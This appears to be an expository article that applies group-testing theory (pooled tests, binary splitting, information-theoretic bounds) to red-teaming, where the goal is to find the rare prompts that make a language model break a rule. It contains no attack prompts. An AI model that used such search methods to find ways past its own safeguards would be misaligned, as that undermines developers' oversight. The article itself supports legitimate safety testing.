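# Adaptive group testing and the search for rare failing inputs in red-teaming

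## What do red-teaming and group testing have in common?

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, ideally before the public finds out how. Group testing is a branch of statistics and combinatorics about finding a few defective items in a large collection by testing the items in groups instead of one at a time. The two fields developed separately, but both involve searching for rare failures among too many items to check individually. Group testing researchers have spent eighty years proving theorems about how many tests this takes. Those theorems may not apply to red-teaming, because they rely on assumptions that suit blood samples but may not hold for language models.

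### How a red-teaming exercise works

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the practice in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To red-team a language model, a tester usually writes or generates a candidate input, typically a prompt, and sends it to the model under examination, called the target model. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the target model's output breaks the rule under test, such as a rule against helping with fraud. This yes-or-no decision is the verdict. A failing input is one that really does make the target model break the rule. Judges make mistakes, so a "yes" verdict does not guarantee a failing input.

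*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) automated the whole loop: one language model generated test cases, the target model answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful answers. In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described a similar loop in mathematical notation, explicitly making each new test case depend on earlier inputs and verdicts and limiting the number of probes. That dependence makes the procedure adaptive, whereas a non-adaptive design fixes all its tests in advance. Huang and colleagues also used only questions with a reference answer, which made responses easier to judge. Much red-teaming looks for harmful outputs instead, and has no reference answers to judge them against.

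This picture covers only part of what "red-teaming" can mean. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming began as a broad exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed, for generative AI, to hunting flaws in individual models. Group testing could help only with the narrow version. Even there, someone must first define what counts as a failure, and that definition may be unclear. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) compares red-teaming that uses a ready-made harm classifier to finding a needle in a haystack, but adds that in reality the needle is often only vaguely described and the haystack is full of different needles.

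Testers work under a fixed budget of tests, queries, tokens or human judgements. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks and, in some of the work, fixed query budgets. Verdicts can be scarcer than queries. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners, one of whom had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, far too many to hire people to read. Another said that human evaluators are hard to recruit and that good model judges are expensive at scale. Most interviewees nevertheless trusted human judgement more. A method that uses fewer queries but leaves a person just as much to read may therefore save little work.

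Failing inputs also get harder to find as developers fix the ones found in earlier rounds. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on Meta's language model, gives a rare measurement of this. Over several rounds of red-teaming and refinement of the 7-billion-parameter version, the number of violating prompts each person found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The time needed to find each one therefore quadrupled, from 33 minutes to a little over two hours. This rate depends on the testers' skill and persistence as well as the model's robustness, so it does not measure prevalence (the share of candidate inputs that fail).

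In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) criticised existing methods for sending every test case to the model by brute force without learning from earlier results. Their method searches a predefined list of user inputs. Group testing can clearly help in this setting, where a known list contains a few unknown failing entries.

### Dorfman's pooled blood tests

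Group testing started with a short note, Dorfman's *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (1943). The US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were screening all men called up for military service for syphilis. A laboratory analysed a blood sample from each man for an antigen that indicated infection. This took one analysis per man, and where infection was rare, most analyses came back negative.

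Robert Dorfman proposed mixing some of the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If the mixture tests negative, all five are cleared with one analysis. If it tests positive, at least one of them is infected, and the laboratory tests each man individually. One blood sample per man is enough for both rounds because the analysis uses so little. The idea may not have been Dorfman's alone. In *Dorfman-Rosenblatt Testing*, Landolfi and Lall (2021) repeat an anecdote that he discussed it with David Rosenblatt, and they add Rosenblatt's name to the method's.

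Dorfman was clear that the scheme was meant to find every infected man so that the army could remove them all. A factory can decide whether to accept a batch by counting the bad items in a sample, but testing a sample of men would not have identified everyone who was infected.

He also named two conditions under which pooling is worthwhile. First, few items must be defective. At a prevalence of 1%, pools of the best size cut the number of tests to about a fifth, but at 30% they save almost nothing. Second, observing a group must be easier or cheaper than observing its members separately. Dorfman gave less attention to two other conditions. He noted in a footnote that syphilis tests could detect the antigen even in great dilution, so healthy blood would not hide infected blood. He also said he would ignore technical failures and operators' errors.

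The modern theory starts from this idealisation. *Group Testing*, a survey of the field by Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), describes the standard model, in which k of n items are defective. A tester may choose any set of items as a pool and test them together. The test is positive if the pool contains at least one defective item and negative otherwise. A positive result does not reveal which items in the pool are defective, or how many. The central question is how many tests it takes to identify the defective items, and which pools to choose.

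### Putting the two side by side

In red-teaming, n is the number of candidate inputs and k is the number that fail, so the prevalence is k/n. The other terms translate as follows.

| Group testing | Syphilis screening | Red-teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | One man's blood sample | One candidate input |
| Positive (defective) item | A sample containing the antigen | A failing input |
| Pool | Blood from several men, mixed | A set of candidate inputs covered by one test |
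| Test | One laboratory analysis | A query to the target model, plus a verdict on its output |
| Noise | Laboratory error, or antigen too dilute to detect | A wrong verdict, or a failure that does not show up in the pool |
| Budget | The number of analyses the laboratory can run | A fixed number of queries, tokens or human judgements |

Most of the rows are easy to fill in, but the pool is harder because ordinary red-teaming sends one candidate input per query and has no usual step like mixing blood samples. The comparison rests on four assumptions, each of which needs checking against evidence about language models.

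1. An input either fails or does not. A man called up in 1943 was infected or he was not, and a second analysis would not change that. A language model usually draws its response at random from many possible ones, and *DiveR-CT* (2024), a method for automated red-teaming, builds this into its definition of the task. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports prompts that produced no failure in five attempts and then failed when the researchers sampled further.

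2. One test can cover many inputs. Blood mixes, and a mixture containing antigen still tests positive. It is not obvious what it would mean to mix forty prompts, or whether a model that fails on one of them alone would still fail on it in company. Even medicine has limits here. *A Note on Double Pooling Tests* (2020) points out that beyond a certain pool size dilution causes too many missed infections.

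3. A test costs the same whatever the size of the pool. One analysis was one analysis, whether the tube held blood from two men or from eleven. Model providers commonly charge by the token, and a person who has to read forty answers needs longer than a person who reads one. Dorfman's second condition fails if the price of a pooled test grows in step with the pool.

4. Verdicts are either always right or wrong independently of one another. The simplest theorems assume no errors at all. Many of the noisy versions let each test go wrong by chance, as if by a separate coin flip, in which case repeating a test helps. A judge with a blind spot behaves differently, since it can make the same mistake however often it sees the same output. Practitioners have met the random kind of error too: one of those whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed complained that a model judge's scores could vary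 for the same prompt.

Literature searches have found no published study that applies group testing to red-team prompts. Aldridge and colleagues list applications from DNA sequencing to denial-of-service attacks, including several in machine learning, but not red-teaming. They call the list incomplete, so the omission alone is weak evidence that no such study exists. The closest related work is *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023), which applies pooled tests to images.

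The closest red-teaming work to group testing is *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026), which searches for categories of user queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, in which the target model often violates a principle of good character. Group testing saves tests by checking many items at once, but this method tests each query separately. To score a category, it samples many queries, sends each one to the target model and scores every response, so a category with fifty sampled queries requires fifty queries to the model. How well group testing theory fits red-teaming practice is therefore an open question. The evidence so far is indirect, consisting of proven theorems and of measurements of models and judges made for other purposes.

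### Ten failing prompts among ten thousand

To compare methods on a single example, suppose a tester has n = 10,000 candidate prompts, of which k = 10 are failing inputs, a prevalence of 0.1%. These numbers are invented for convenience. The tester does not know which prompts fail and would not normally know how many do.

The natural baseline is to test the prompts one at a time in random order. If each prompt always passes or always fails and the judge is always right, a budget of B tests finds B × k/n failing inputs on average, which here is one per thousand tests. A tester who runs 1,000 tests still has about a 35% chance of finding no failures.

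If a tester runs the 10,000 prompts in random order, the first failure turns up on average at about test 909. The ten failing prompts divide the 9,990 harmless ones into eleven stretches: one before the first failing prompt, nine between neighbouring ones and one after the last. Random ordering gives every stretch the same average length, 9,990/11, or about 908 prompts, and the first failing prompt comes right after the first stretch. In general, if k of n prompts fail, the average is (n + 1)/(k + 1) tests. The distribution is skewed, so half of all testers would find a failure within about 670 tests, but a minority would need several thousand.

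How bad this baseline looks depends on the tester's goal. A tester who only needs to show that the model can break the rule, for instance to delay a release, can stop at the first failing input, after those 909 tests on average.

Finding all ten takes many more tests. The last one turns up, on average, at about test 9,092, and a tester who doesn't know there are exactly ten has to test the whole list to be sure. Finding every case was the army's aim, and most group-testing theorems address that problem. Red-teamers often want something in between. *DiveR-CT* looks for a large and varied set of failing prompts. Huang and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that rewards each distinct kind of failure and stops giving credit after a set number of examples of the same kind. If nine of the ten failing prompts were rewordings of one another, they would add little to the score after the first few,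 whereas the standard group-testing model counts every defective item equally.

A third aim is to estimate how common failing inputs are without necessarily identifying any. Group testing has a separate literature on this, which includes Damaschke and Sheikh Muhammad's *Bounds for Nonadaptive Group Tests to Estimate the Amount of Defectives*. Biologists use pooled tests to estimate what share of insects carry a plant disease. They put a group of insects on a plant and wait to see whether it sickens, without needing to know which insect infected it. In the running example, 1,000 prompts drawn at random would nearly always include between zero and three failing ones, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3% when the true rate is 0.1%. Although 1,000 tests are more than enough on average to find one failure, they give only a rough estimate of the prevalence.

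Estimation also conflicts with the other two aims. A tester hunting for failures follows promising leads, so the share of failures among the prompts tried will usually exceed the share in the full list. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that such targeted testing violates the classical methods' assumption that the sampling scheme is specified in advance. If a tester picks 200 of 10,000 prompts on hunches and 8 of them fail, the 4% failure rate is very little evidence about the other 9,800 prompts.

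## How many pooled tests find every failing input if verdicts are always right?

A tester with 10,000 candidate prompts, ten of which fail, can find all ten with about 120 pooled tests. Testing the prompts one at a time takes nearly 10,000 tests, and no procedure can guarantee success with fewer than 112. These figures assume that the standard group-testing model holds, that every test counts equally, and that the judge is never wrong; wrong verdicts increase the number of tests needed.

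### The counting bound

The minimum of 112 comes from a counting argument. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different strings of results. If two different sets of failing prompts would produce the same string, the tester cannot tell them apart and has to guess. A tester who wants certainty therefore needs a separate string for every possible set. The number of possible sets is "n choose k", the number of ways to pick k items out of n, so

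2^T ≥ (n choose k), which means T ≥ log₂(n choose k).

There are about 2.7 × 10^33 ways to pick ten prompts out of 10,000, so identifying the ten that fail takes 111.1 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of that number. Each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, and the number of tests must be whole, so the bound is 112.

The bound also applies to adaptive testing. Two sets that give the same results lead an adaptive tester to the same choices, so the tester still cannot tell them apart. Accepting some risk of error reduces the number of tests very little. Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge proved in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) that the chance of identifying the whole set correctly is at most 2^T divided by (n choose k), so a tester who accepts a 50% chance of success still needs at least 111 tests. Lucky runs don't help much either, because any procedure that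 always finds the full set needs at least 109 tests on average.

The argument does not show that 112 tests are enough, because it applies to any yes-or-no questions, while a pooled test reveals only whether anything in the pool fails. A tester cannot ask whether the number of failing prompts in a pool is odd, for example.

### From Dorfman's pools to repeated halving

With pools of m prompts, Dorfman's two rounds take at most n/m + km tests. The first round tests n/m pools, and the second tests each of the m prompts in every positive pool. There are at most k positive pools, which happens when every failing prompt lands in a different one. Larger pools mean fewer tests in the first round but more in the second. The maximum total is smallest when the pool size is √(n/k), which makes it 2√(nk). In the running example, that means pools of about 32 prompts and about 316 tests in each round, or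 632 altogether. This is far fewer than 10,000, but still more than five times the counting bound.

Much of the waste is in the second round, where the tester runs 32 individual tests on a pool that nearly always contains just one failing prompt. Aldridge and colleagues describe two improvements. Sterrett suggested testing a positive pool one item at a time only until the first defective item turns up, then testing the rest of the pool together, since the remaining items are probably fine. Sobel and Groll went further with binary splitting, which means testing half of a positive pool, keeping whichever half must contain a failing prompt, and repeating until one prompt is left.

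Suppose a pool contains 16 prompts, of which numbers 11 and 14 fail. The search goes as follows.

| Test | Prompts tested | Result | What the tester can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1–16 | Positive | At least one of the 16 fails |
| 2 | 1–8 | Negative | 1–8 are harmless, so a failing prompt is among 9–16 |
| 3 | 9–12 | Positive | A failing prompt is among 9–12 |
| 4 | 9–10 | Negative | 9 and 10 are harmless, so 11 or 12 fails |
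| 5 | 11 | Positive | 11 fails |

The first test showed that the pool of 16 contained a failing prompt, and the second showed that the first eight prompts were harmless. The other eight must therefore include a failing prompt, so the tester doesn't need to test them as a group. Narrowing the 16 prompts to one took four tests after the first. In general, finding one failing prompt in a positive pool of b prompts takes log₂ b further tests, rounded up.

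The search always finds the lowest-numbered failing prompt and clears every prompt before it. Prompts 12 to 16 are still unresolved, and prompt 14, which also fails, has not been found yet. A sixth test, on prompts 12 to 16 together, is positive, and finding prompt 14 then takes at most three more tests.

The simplest way to use this on a long list is to treat the whole list as one pool, find a failing prompt, remove it and start again. Finding each failing prompt among 10,000 takes at most 14 tests, so finding ten takes at most 140 if the tester knows there are exactly ten. Otherwise, the tester also needs one test before each search to check whether any failing prompts remain, and one after the last search to confirm that none do, for a total of at most 151. In general, finding k failing prompts among n takes at most k log₂ n + O(k) tests, where O(k) is a number of extra tests at most proportional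 to k.

### Why half the tests should come back positive

Repeatedly splitting the whole list wastes the early tests. The first halving test covers 5,000 prompts, and the chance that all ten failing prompts are in the other half is about one in a thousand. A positive result is therefore almost certain, and the tester learns almost nothing from getting one. Testing a single random prompt has the opposite problem, since the result is negative 999 times out of a thousand.

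Information theory puts a number on this. If a test has probability p of being positive, the tester learns on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The expected information from a test is largest when p is one half, where it equals one bit. At p = 0.001 or p = 0.999 it is only 0.011 bits. At that rate, collecting the 111 missing bits takes nearly 10,000 tests, which is why testing prompts individually is so slow.

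In the running example, a pool of about 670 prompts has an even chance of containing a failing one. Hwang's generalised binary splitting uses pools near this size, but restricts them to powers of two so that they halve evenly. A pool of 512 is positive about 41% of the time, so testing it yields 0.98 bits of information. A negative result clears all 512 prompts at once. If the result is positive, the tester finds a failing prompt with nine more tests and returns any unresolved prompts to the list.

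Each failing prompt takes at most ten tests, one for the pool and nine for the search, so all ten take at most 100. Each negative pool takes one test, and there is room for at most 19 full negative pools and one partial pool at the end, so the total is at most 120 tests. Hwang's full procedure adjusts the pool size as it goes, and Baldassini and colleagues give its guaranteed maximum for any n and k as log₂(n choose k) + k tests, or 121 here. Aldridge and colleagues write this as k log₂(n/k) + O(k), which shows how the number of tests grows with the length of the list. The formula has log₂(n/k) instead of the log₂ n for splitting the whole list because each search starts from a pool of roughly n/k prompts.

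Hwang's method needs a rough idea of k to choose the pool size, but a wrong guess doesn't add very many tests. If a tester expected forty failing prompts but only ten existed, they might use pools of 128 and would need at most about 160 tests to find all ten.

### What adaptivity buys

Group-testing researchers compare procedures by their rate, the number of bits learned per test, which is log₂(n choose k) divided by T. In the running example the rate is 0.011 for individual testing, 0.18 for Dorfman's method and 0.92 for Hwang's. The capacity is the highest rate that any procedure can approach as the list grows and the chance of error shrinks to zero. Baldassini and colleagues proved that the capacity of adaptive testing is 1, the most the counting bound allows, as long as k grows more slowly than n. Their proof uses Hwang's method, which needs at most k tests more than the counting bound.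 As failing items become rarer, those k extra tests become negligible compared with the bound.

A good non-adaptive design puts every prompt into the same number of randomly chosen pools, sized so that about half of them come back positive. Any prompt that appears in a negative pool is harmless. But a prompt is masked if every pool containing it also contains another prompt that fails. Those pools will all be positive whether or not the masked prompt fails, so the tester cannot tell whether it does. An adaptive tester could test the prompt again with prompts already known to be harmless.

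Masking is rare when few prompts fail and common when many do. In the theory, the number of failing items, k, grows as a power of the list length, n, so that k = n^α. Aldridge and colleagues report that fixed designs also reach a rate of 1 when α is at most 0.409, so adaptivity gains nothing in the limit for sparse problems. Above that value, the best possible rate for a fixed design is 0.693(1 − α)/α, which falls steadily to zero as α approaches 1. *Optimal group testing* (2019), which they single out as a breakthrough, proved that no fixed design can do better. For 10,000 prompts, the threshold corresponds to about 43 failing prompts, well above the ten in the running example. With 100 failing prompts, α is 0.5 and a fixed design needs about 44% more tests than an adaptive one. These results are limits for very long lists, so they are only a guide at this size.

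If a fixed share of items fails however long the list is, fixed designs do even worse. *Individual testing is optimal for nonadaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2018) proved that with fewer than n tests, the chance of error cannot shrink to zero as the list grows. How long the list must be before this matters depends on the share that fails. Comparing the leading terms of the formulas suggests that fixed pools stop being worthwhile at roughly 1,200 prompts when 10% fail, but only at more than 10^200 prompts when 0.1% fail, as in the running example.

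All these results for fixed designs allow a small chance of error, and certainty takes many more tests. The usual way to guarantee it is to design the pools so that, whichever k prompts fail, every harmless prompt appears in at least one pool without any of them. Hu and Zhang (2026), in *A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture*, settled a decades-old question by proving that such a design needs at least (k + 1)² tests if it uses fewer tests than there are items. For ten failing prompts this minimum is 121, which happens to match the number Hwang guarantees is enough, but the random construction that Aldridge and colleagues describe needs about 2,600 tests for a list of 10,000. If 99 or more prompts in that list fail, (k + 1)² is at least 10,000, so a design of this kind saves no tests over individual testing. An adaptive tester can find 100 failing prompts with certainty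 in about 855 tests.

### Getting most of the gain in two to four rounds

Fully adaptive testing is slow because the tester has to wait for each verdict before choosing the next pool, whereas a tester with a fixed design can send every pool at once. If human judges return verdicts once a day, running 121 tests one after another would take about four months.

Two rounds are enough to avoid most of this delay. The tester can improve on Dorfman's method by putting each prompt in several pools in the first round. For example, the tester might shuffle the 10,000 prompts nine times, each time dividing them into 15 pools of about 667, for a total of 135 tests. In any one shuffle, a harmless prompt has about an even chance of sharing its pool with a failing one. The chance that this happens in all nine shuffles is about one in 500, so about 19 harmless prompts remain uncleared. The second round tests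 these and the ten failing prompts individually. The whole search averages about 164 tests, roughly a quarter of Dorfman's total, and takes two days instead of four months. The result is certain, because every prompt has either appeared in a negative pool or had its own test.

Two-round methods that insist on certainty cannot do much better than this. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof by Mézard and Toninelli that their rate cannot exceed about 0.69 in the limit, and the example above already reaches 0.68. There are two ways past this barrier:

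- **Accept a small chance of error.** Two rounds can then reach a rate of 1. The first round produces a list of k suspects that is nearly right. The second tests each suspect individually and, at the same time, runs a fresh set of pools on everything else to catch the few failing items that the first round missed.
- **Add two more rounds.** Damaschke and Sheikh Muhammad showed that four rounds reach a rate of 1 with certainty. The first discards groups of items that contain no failures, and the second picks out the groups that contain exactly one and identifies it. The last two rounds deal with the few groups that contain more.

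Both results describe very long lists, so a tester with 10,000 prompts should expect to need somewhat more tests. A red-team that can run queries in parallel will probably still prefer 164 tests in two batches to 121 in sequence.

### Where pooling stops helping

Pooling saves less as failing prompts become more common. *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime* (Aldridge, 2019) analyses a version of Hwang's method for lists in which a fixed share of items fails. For any share up to one half, the method needs at most 1.11 times as many tests as the counting bound. Applying Aldridge's formula and Dorfman's to 10,000 prompts, with the best pool size in each case, gives these approximate worst-case totals.

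| Failing prompts | Counting bound | Adaptive splitting | Dorfman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (0.1%) | 112 | 120 | 632 |
| 100 (1%) | 800 | 855 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 (10%) | 4,700 | 5,100 | 6,300 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 7,200 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| 3,000 (30%) | 8,800 | 9,500 | No saving |

When 30% of prompts fail, the best pools for splitting contain only two prompts. If a pair tests negative, one test clears both prompts. If it tests positive, a second test checks one of the two prompts, and in the worst case that prompt fails and the tester learns nothing about the other. Each failing prompt then takes two tests and each harmless one takes half a test, so finding k failing prompts among n takes 2k + (n − k)/2 tests. This is fewer than the n tests needed to check every prompt individually only if k is less than n/3.

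Hu, Hwang and Wang conjectured that no procedure beats individual testing once a third of the items fail. Riccio and Colbourn have come closest to proving this, by showing that no adaptive procedure beats individual testing in the worst case when k is at least 0.369n. Aldridge and colleagues still describe the n/3 cutoff as a conjecture in the 2026 edition of their survey, so the question remains open for failure rates between 33.3% and 36.9%.

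The cutoff is slightly different when the goal is to minimize the average number of tests. The usual assumption here is that each item independently fails with probability p and is harmless with probability q = 1 − p. Ungar proved in 1960 that individual testing is optimal if and only if p is at least (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) describes the two-item procedure behind this number.

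1. Test the pair together. With probability q² both are harmless, and one test was enough.
2. Otherwise, test the first item alone. If it is harmless, the second must be the failing one, so the tester has used two tests. This happens with probability pq.
3. If the first item fails, test the second as well. This makes three tests and happens with probability p.

The average number of tests is q² + 2pq + 3p, which simplifies to 3 − q − q². Testing the two items separately always takes two tests, so pooling them saves tests on average only if q + q² is greater than 1, which means that p is below 0.382. At that value the two methods tie. The hard part of Ungar's theorem is showing that larger pools and more elaborate schemes cannot beat testing items separately above the cutoff. Below it, pooling helps, but according to *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure*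 (2025), the optimal method for a general number of items is still unknown.

These cutoffs are far above the prevalence in the running example, but they could matter for part of a list. During the Covid-19 pandemic, pooled testing suited screening people without symptoms, because people who were already ill were too likely to test positive. Similarly, if earlier rounds of red-teaming suggest that the target model fails on about half the prompts of a certain type, the tester should test those prompts one at a time and pool only the rest.

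## What can a budget too small to find every failing input still find?

Finding all ten failing prompts in the running example takes at least 112 pooled tests, and splitting takes at most 120. With only 60 tests, a tester who splits pools adaptively still finds about five of the ten, while one who fixes 60 random pools in advance almost certainly cannot prove that any particular prompt fails. As before, these figures assume that each prompt either always fails or never does, that verdicts are right, and that a pool of any size counts as one test.

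### The chance of finding all ten

Baldassini and colleagues showed that T tests can identify all k failing inputs among n with probability at most 2^T divided by (n choose k), so each test removed halves this upper bound.

| Tests | Highest possible chance of identifying all ten |
| --- | --- |
| 111 | 95% |
| 110 | 47% |
| 105 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 60 | 1 in 2.4 × 10^15 |

An older bound, which Aldridge and colleagues also quote, caps the chance of finding every failing prompt at T divided by log₂(n choose k), or 54% with 60 tests. The newer bound shows that a tester with half the necessary tests has almost no chance of finding them all. But identifying nine of the ten counts as a failure under this bound, so it doesn't show how many failing prompts the tester might find.

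### Splitting finds about five

Testing 60 prompts one at a time finds 0.06 failing prompts on average. About 94% of testers would find none.

If the tester shuffles the list and splits pools of 512, finding each failing prompt takes about 11.3 tests on average, ten for the search and 1.3 for negative pools along the way. With a budget of 60 tests, the tester finds five failing prompts about 91% of the time and four nearly all the rest of the time, for an average of 4.9. The tester never finds fewer than four, because four searches take 40 tests and the list has room for at most 19 full negative pools, for a total of at most 59 tests.

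On a long list, a tester who stops Hwang's method after 70% of the tests needed to finish will have found about 70% of the failing items. Truong, Aldridge and Scarlett (2020), in *On the All-Or-Nothing Behavior of Bernoulli Group Testing*, describe this behaviour as degrading gracefully. The method confirms each failing item as soon as the search for it ends, so the earlier finds remain valid if the budget runs out.

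No other method could do much better with 60 tests. *On Detecting Some Defective Items in Group Testing* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2023) shows why, using a variant of the counting argument for finding ℓ of the failing items. A list of ℓ items is a correct answer for every failing set that contains them, so many failing sets can share the same string of test results. That lowers the minimum from about k log₂(n/k) tests to about ℓ log₂(n/k). An exact calculation for the running example shows that no procedure limited to 60 tests has more than a 17% chance of correctly naming six failing prompts.

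### Why random pools can fail all at once

The standard random design, called a Bernoulli design, puts each prompt into each pool independently with the same probability. In the running example this probability is 6.7%, which makes half the pools positive on average. Each result then carries about as much information as a yes-or-no answer can, so the design looks efficient.

When each item is assigned to each pool independently at random, there is a sharp threshold at about k log₂(n/k) tests, where n is the number of items and k is the number that fail. In the running example, the threshold is 100 tests. On long lists, a tester with slightly more tests can identify nearly all the failing items, while a tester with slightly fewer can identify almost none. Truong and colleagues proved the second result for cases where failing items are very rare, and *It was "all" for "nothing"* (Niles-Weed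 and Zadik, 2021) extended it to any k that grows more slowly than n. According to Aldridge and colleagues, the same threshold holds for designs that put every item into the same number of pools.

Truong and colleagues first prove that below the threshold, nobody can reliably tell the real test results from coin flips unrelated to the pools. They then consider one more test. A tester who could name even a small share of the failing items could predict its result slightly better than chance, since a pool containing those items would be positive. The first step rules out such a prediction, so no tester can reliably name even that small share.

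Splitting uses about eleven tests to find one failing prompt, then moves on to the next. Testing random pools instead gives a little information about all ten at once, so it identifies hardly any of them until there is enough information to identify nearly all.

With 60 random pools in the running example, about 30 come back negative. A harmless prompt has a one-in-eight chance of appearing in none of those 30, so roughly 1,260 suspects remain, including the ten that fail. Each positive pool contains about 84 harmless suspects, so a positive result doesn't identify the failing prompt. If the tester ranks the suspects by how many positive pools they appear in, the top ten will include one or two failing prompts on average. This is better than nothing because the theorem describes long lists and the threshold is not sharp when k is only ten. The shortlist would also help a tester who could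 run a second round, since failing prompts are eight times more common among the suspects than in the full list. But this is still a poor result compared with five confirmed failures.

### Leaving part of the list untested

A tester who has to fix all the pools in advance can avoid this collapse by ignoring some of the prompts. Suppose the tester is willing to miss a fraction g of the failing inputs. Truong and colleagues' solution is to discard slightly less than that fraction of the list at random, and spend the whole budget on the rest. The remaining list contains about (1 − g)k failing inputs, so finding nearly all of them takes about

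(1 − g) k log₂(n/k) tests.

For the running example, the formula implies that 50 tests should be enough to find about five failing prompts among a random half of the list. With so few failing prompts, the formula is only a rough guide, and a real tester would need some spare tests. On long lists, no design can do better, even an adaptive one.

The drawback is that the tester has to decide how many inputs to leave out before seeing any results. If the budget is larger than expected, extra tests on the chosen half cannot find failures in the other half. Truong and colleagues left open whether any fixed design can, like splitting, find more failures with every additional test.

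Tolerating a few mistakes also helps when failing inputs are more common. A fixed design needs extra tests when the list contains 100 failing prompts, but in the limit it doesn't need them if it may misclassify a small share of those prompts.

Reporting harmless prompts as failures wastes the developers' time, so a red team may prefer to miss a few failures instead. McMorrow and Scarlett (2025), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*, studied designs that may miss a few failing items but must not report harmless ones as failing. They proved that avoiding these false reports requires no extra tests in the limit, but their method for interpreting the results takes exponential time. A much faster method searches for positive pools in which every item but one has been cleared, and it needs up to 44% more tests.

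### Finding just one, or a few

Sometimes finding one failing input is enough. *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2026) notes that a few confirmed defectives may suffice to trigger the next step, such as isolating an infected cluster.

If at least one of the 10,000 prompts fails, repeatedly halving the whole list finds a failing one in at most 14 tests. By Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon's lower bound, 13 tests cannot guarantee this, even if the tester knows that exactly ten fail. Starting with pools of 512 takes 11.3 tests on average but could take up to 29.

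Truong and colleagues also give a design that isolates one failing input without any adaptivity:

1. Pick n/k prompts at random, which is 1,000 in the running example. The chance that exactly one of them fails is about 37% on long lists and 39% here.
2. Number them from 0 to 999 and write each number as ten binary digits.
3. For each digit, test two pools: the prompts that have a 1 in that position, and those that have a 0. This makes 20 pools in total.
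4. If exactly one of the 1,000 prompts fails, one pool in each pair is positive, and the positive pools spell out its number. If none fail, every pool is negative. If two or more fail, their numbers differ in at least one digit, so both pools in that pair are positive and the tester knows to give up on this batch.

The design therefore never identifies a harmless prompt as failing. Running c batches at once takes about 2c log₂(n/k) tests and reduces the chance of finding nothing to (1 − 1/e)^c, or about 0.63^c. Sixty tests allow three batches, which give about a 77% chance of isolating at least one failing prompt.

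Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon use a more efficient code for the same task. Each prompt goes into exactly half of the pools, in a unique combination. Twelve pools allow 924 such combinations, so 60 tests can cover five batches of 924 prompts. This raises the chance to about 91%, with all 60 tests sent at the same time.

They also worked out how the number of tests grows when the goal is to find any ℓ of the k failing items. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes that ℓ is at most k/4. "Known" means the tester has an estimate of k accurate to within a factor of four.

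| Procedure | k known | k unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive, small chance of error | ℓ log(n/k) | ℓ log(n/k) |
| Adaptive, always succeeds | Between ℓ log(n/k) + log n and ℓ log(n/ℓ) | ℓ log(n/ℓ) |
| Fixed in advance, small chance of error | ℓ log(n/k) | At most ℓ log² n, and nearly that many are necessary |
| Fixed in advance, always succeeds | k log(n/k) | n |

The bottom row shows how many tests are needed when the design is fixed and success must be certain. When k is known, guaranteeing that you find even one failing item takes about as many tests as finding nearly all of them with high probability. When k is unknown, it takes as many tests as checking every item individually.

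To prove that last result, suppose every item fails and the procedure names item A. If A were harmless and every other item still failed, the procedure would have to name a different item, B. The two cases must therefore produce different test results, which is possible only if some pool contains A alone. If B were harmless too, the procedure would have to name a third item, so some pool must contain B and no other item except possibly A. Repeating this argument through the whole list shows that the procedure needs n different pools.

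If a small chance of error is acceptable, a fixed design can handle an unknown number of failing items, k, by including a separate set of pools for each plausible scale, with k near two, four, eight and so on. Most of these pools are far too large or too small and give almost no information. An adaptive tester can avoid this waste by estimating k first.

### Estimating how many prompts fail

If k prompts fail and each prompt goes into a pool with probability p, the pool is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A tester can therefore estimate k from the share of such pools that test positive. The estimate is poor if p is so high that nearly all the pools are positive, or so low that nearly all are negative.

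Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon find the right range by starting with a tiny pool and roughly squaring its size until a test comes back positive. In the running example, the average pool sizes would be about 1, 3, 11, 176 and 9,900, so the first positive usually comes by the fifth test. A binary search over powers of two then narrows the range. Because the pool sizes increase so fast, the number of tests grows only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

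Aldridge and colleagues report that the best methods estimate k to within a constant factor using about log₂ log₂ k tests on average, plus extra tests that depend on the desired precision and confidence. The double logarithm is only 1.7 when k is 10 and 3.3 when k is 1,000, so in practice the extra tests matter more. Their number grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

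In the running example, 60 tests on random pools of a well-chosen size, about 670 prompts each, estimate k with a standard error of about 1.9, so a typical estimate would be between 8 and 12. Testing prompts one at a time would take a random sample of about 7,400 to be as precise.

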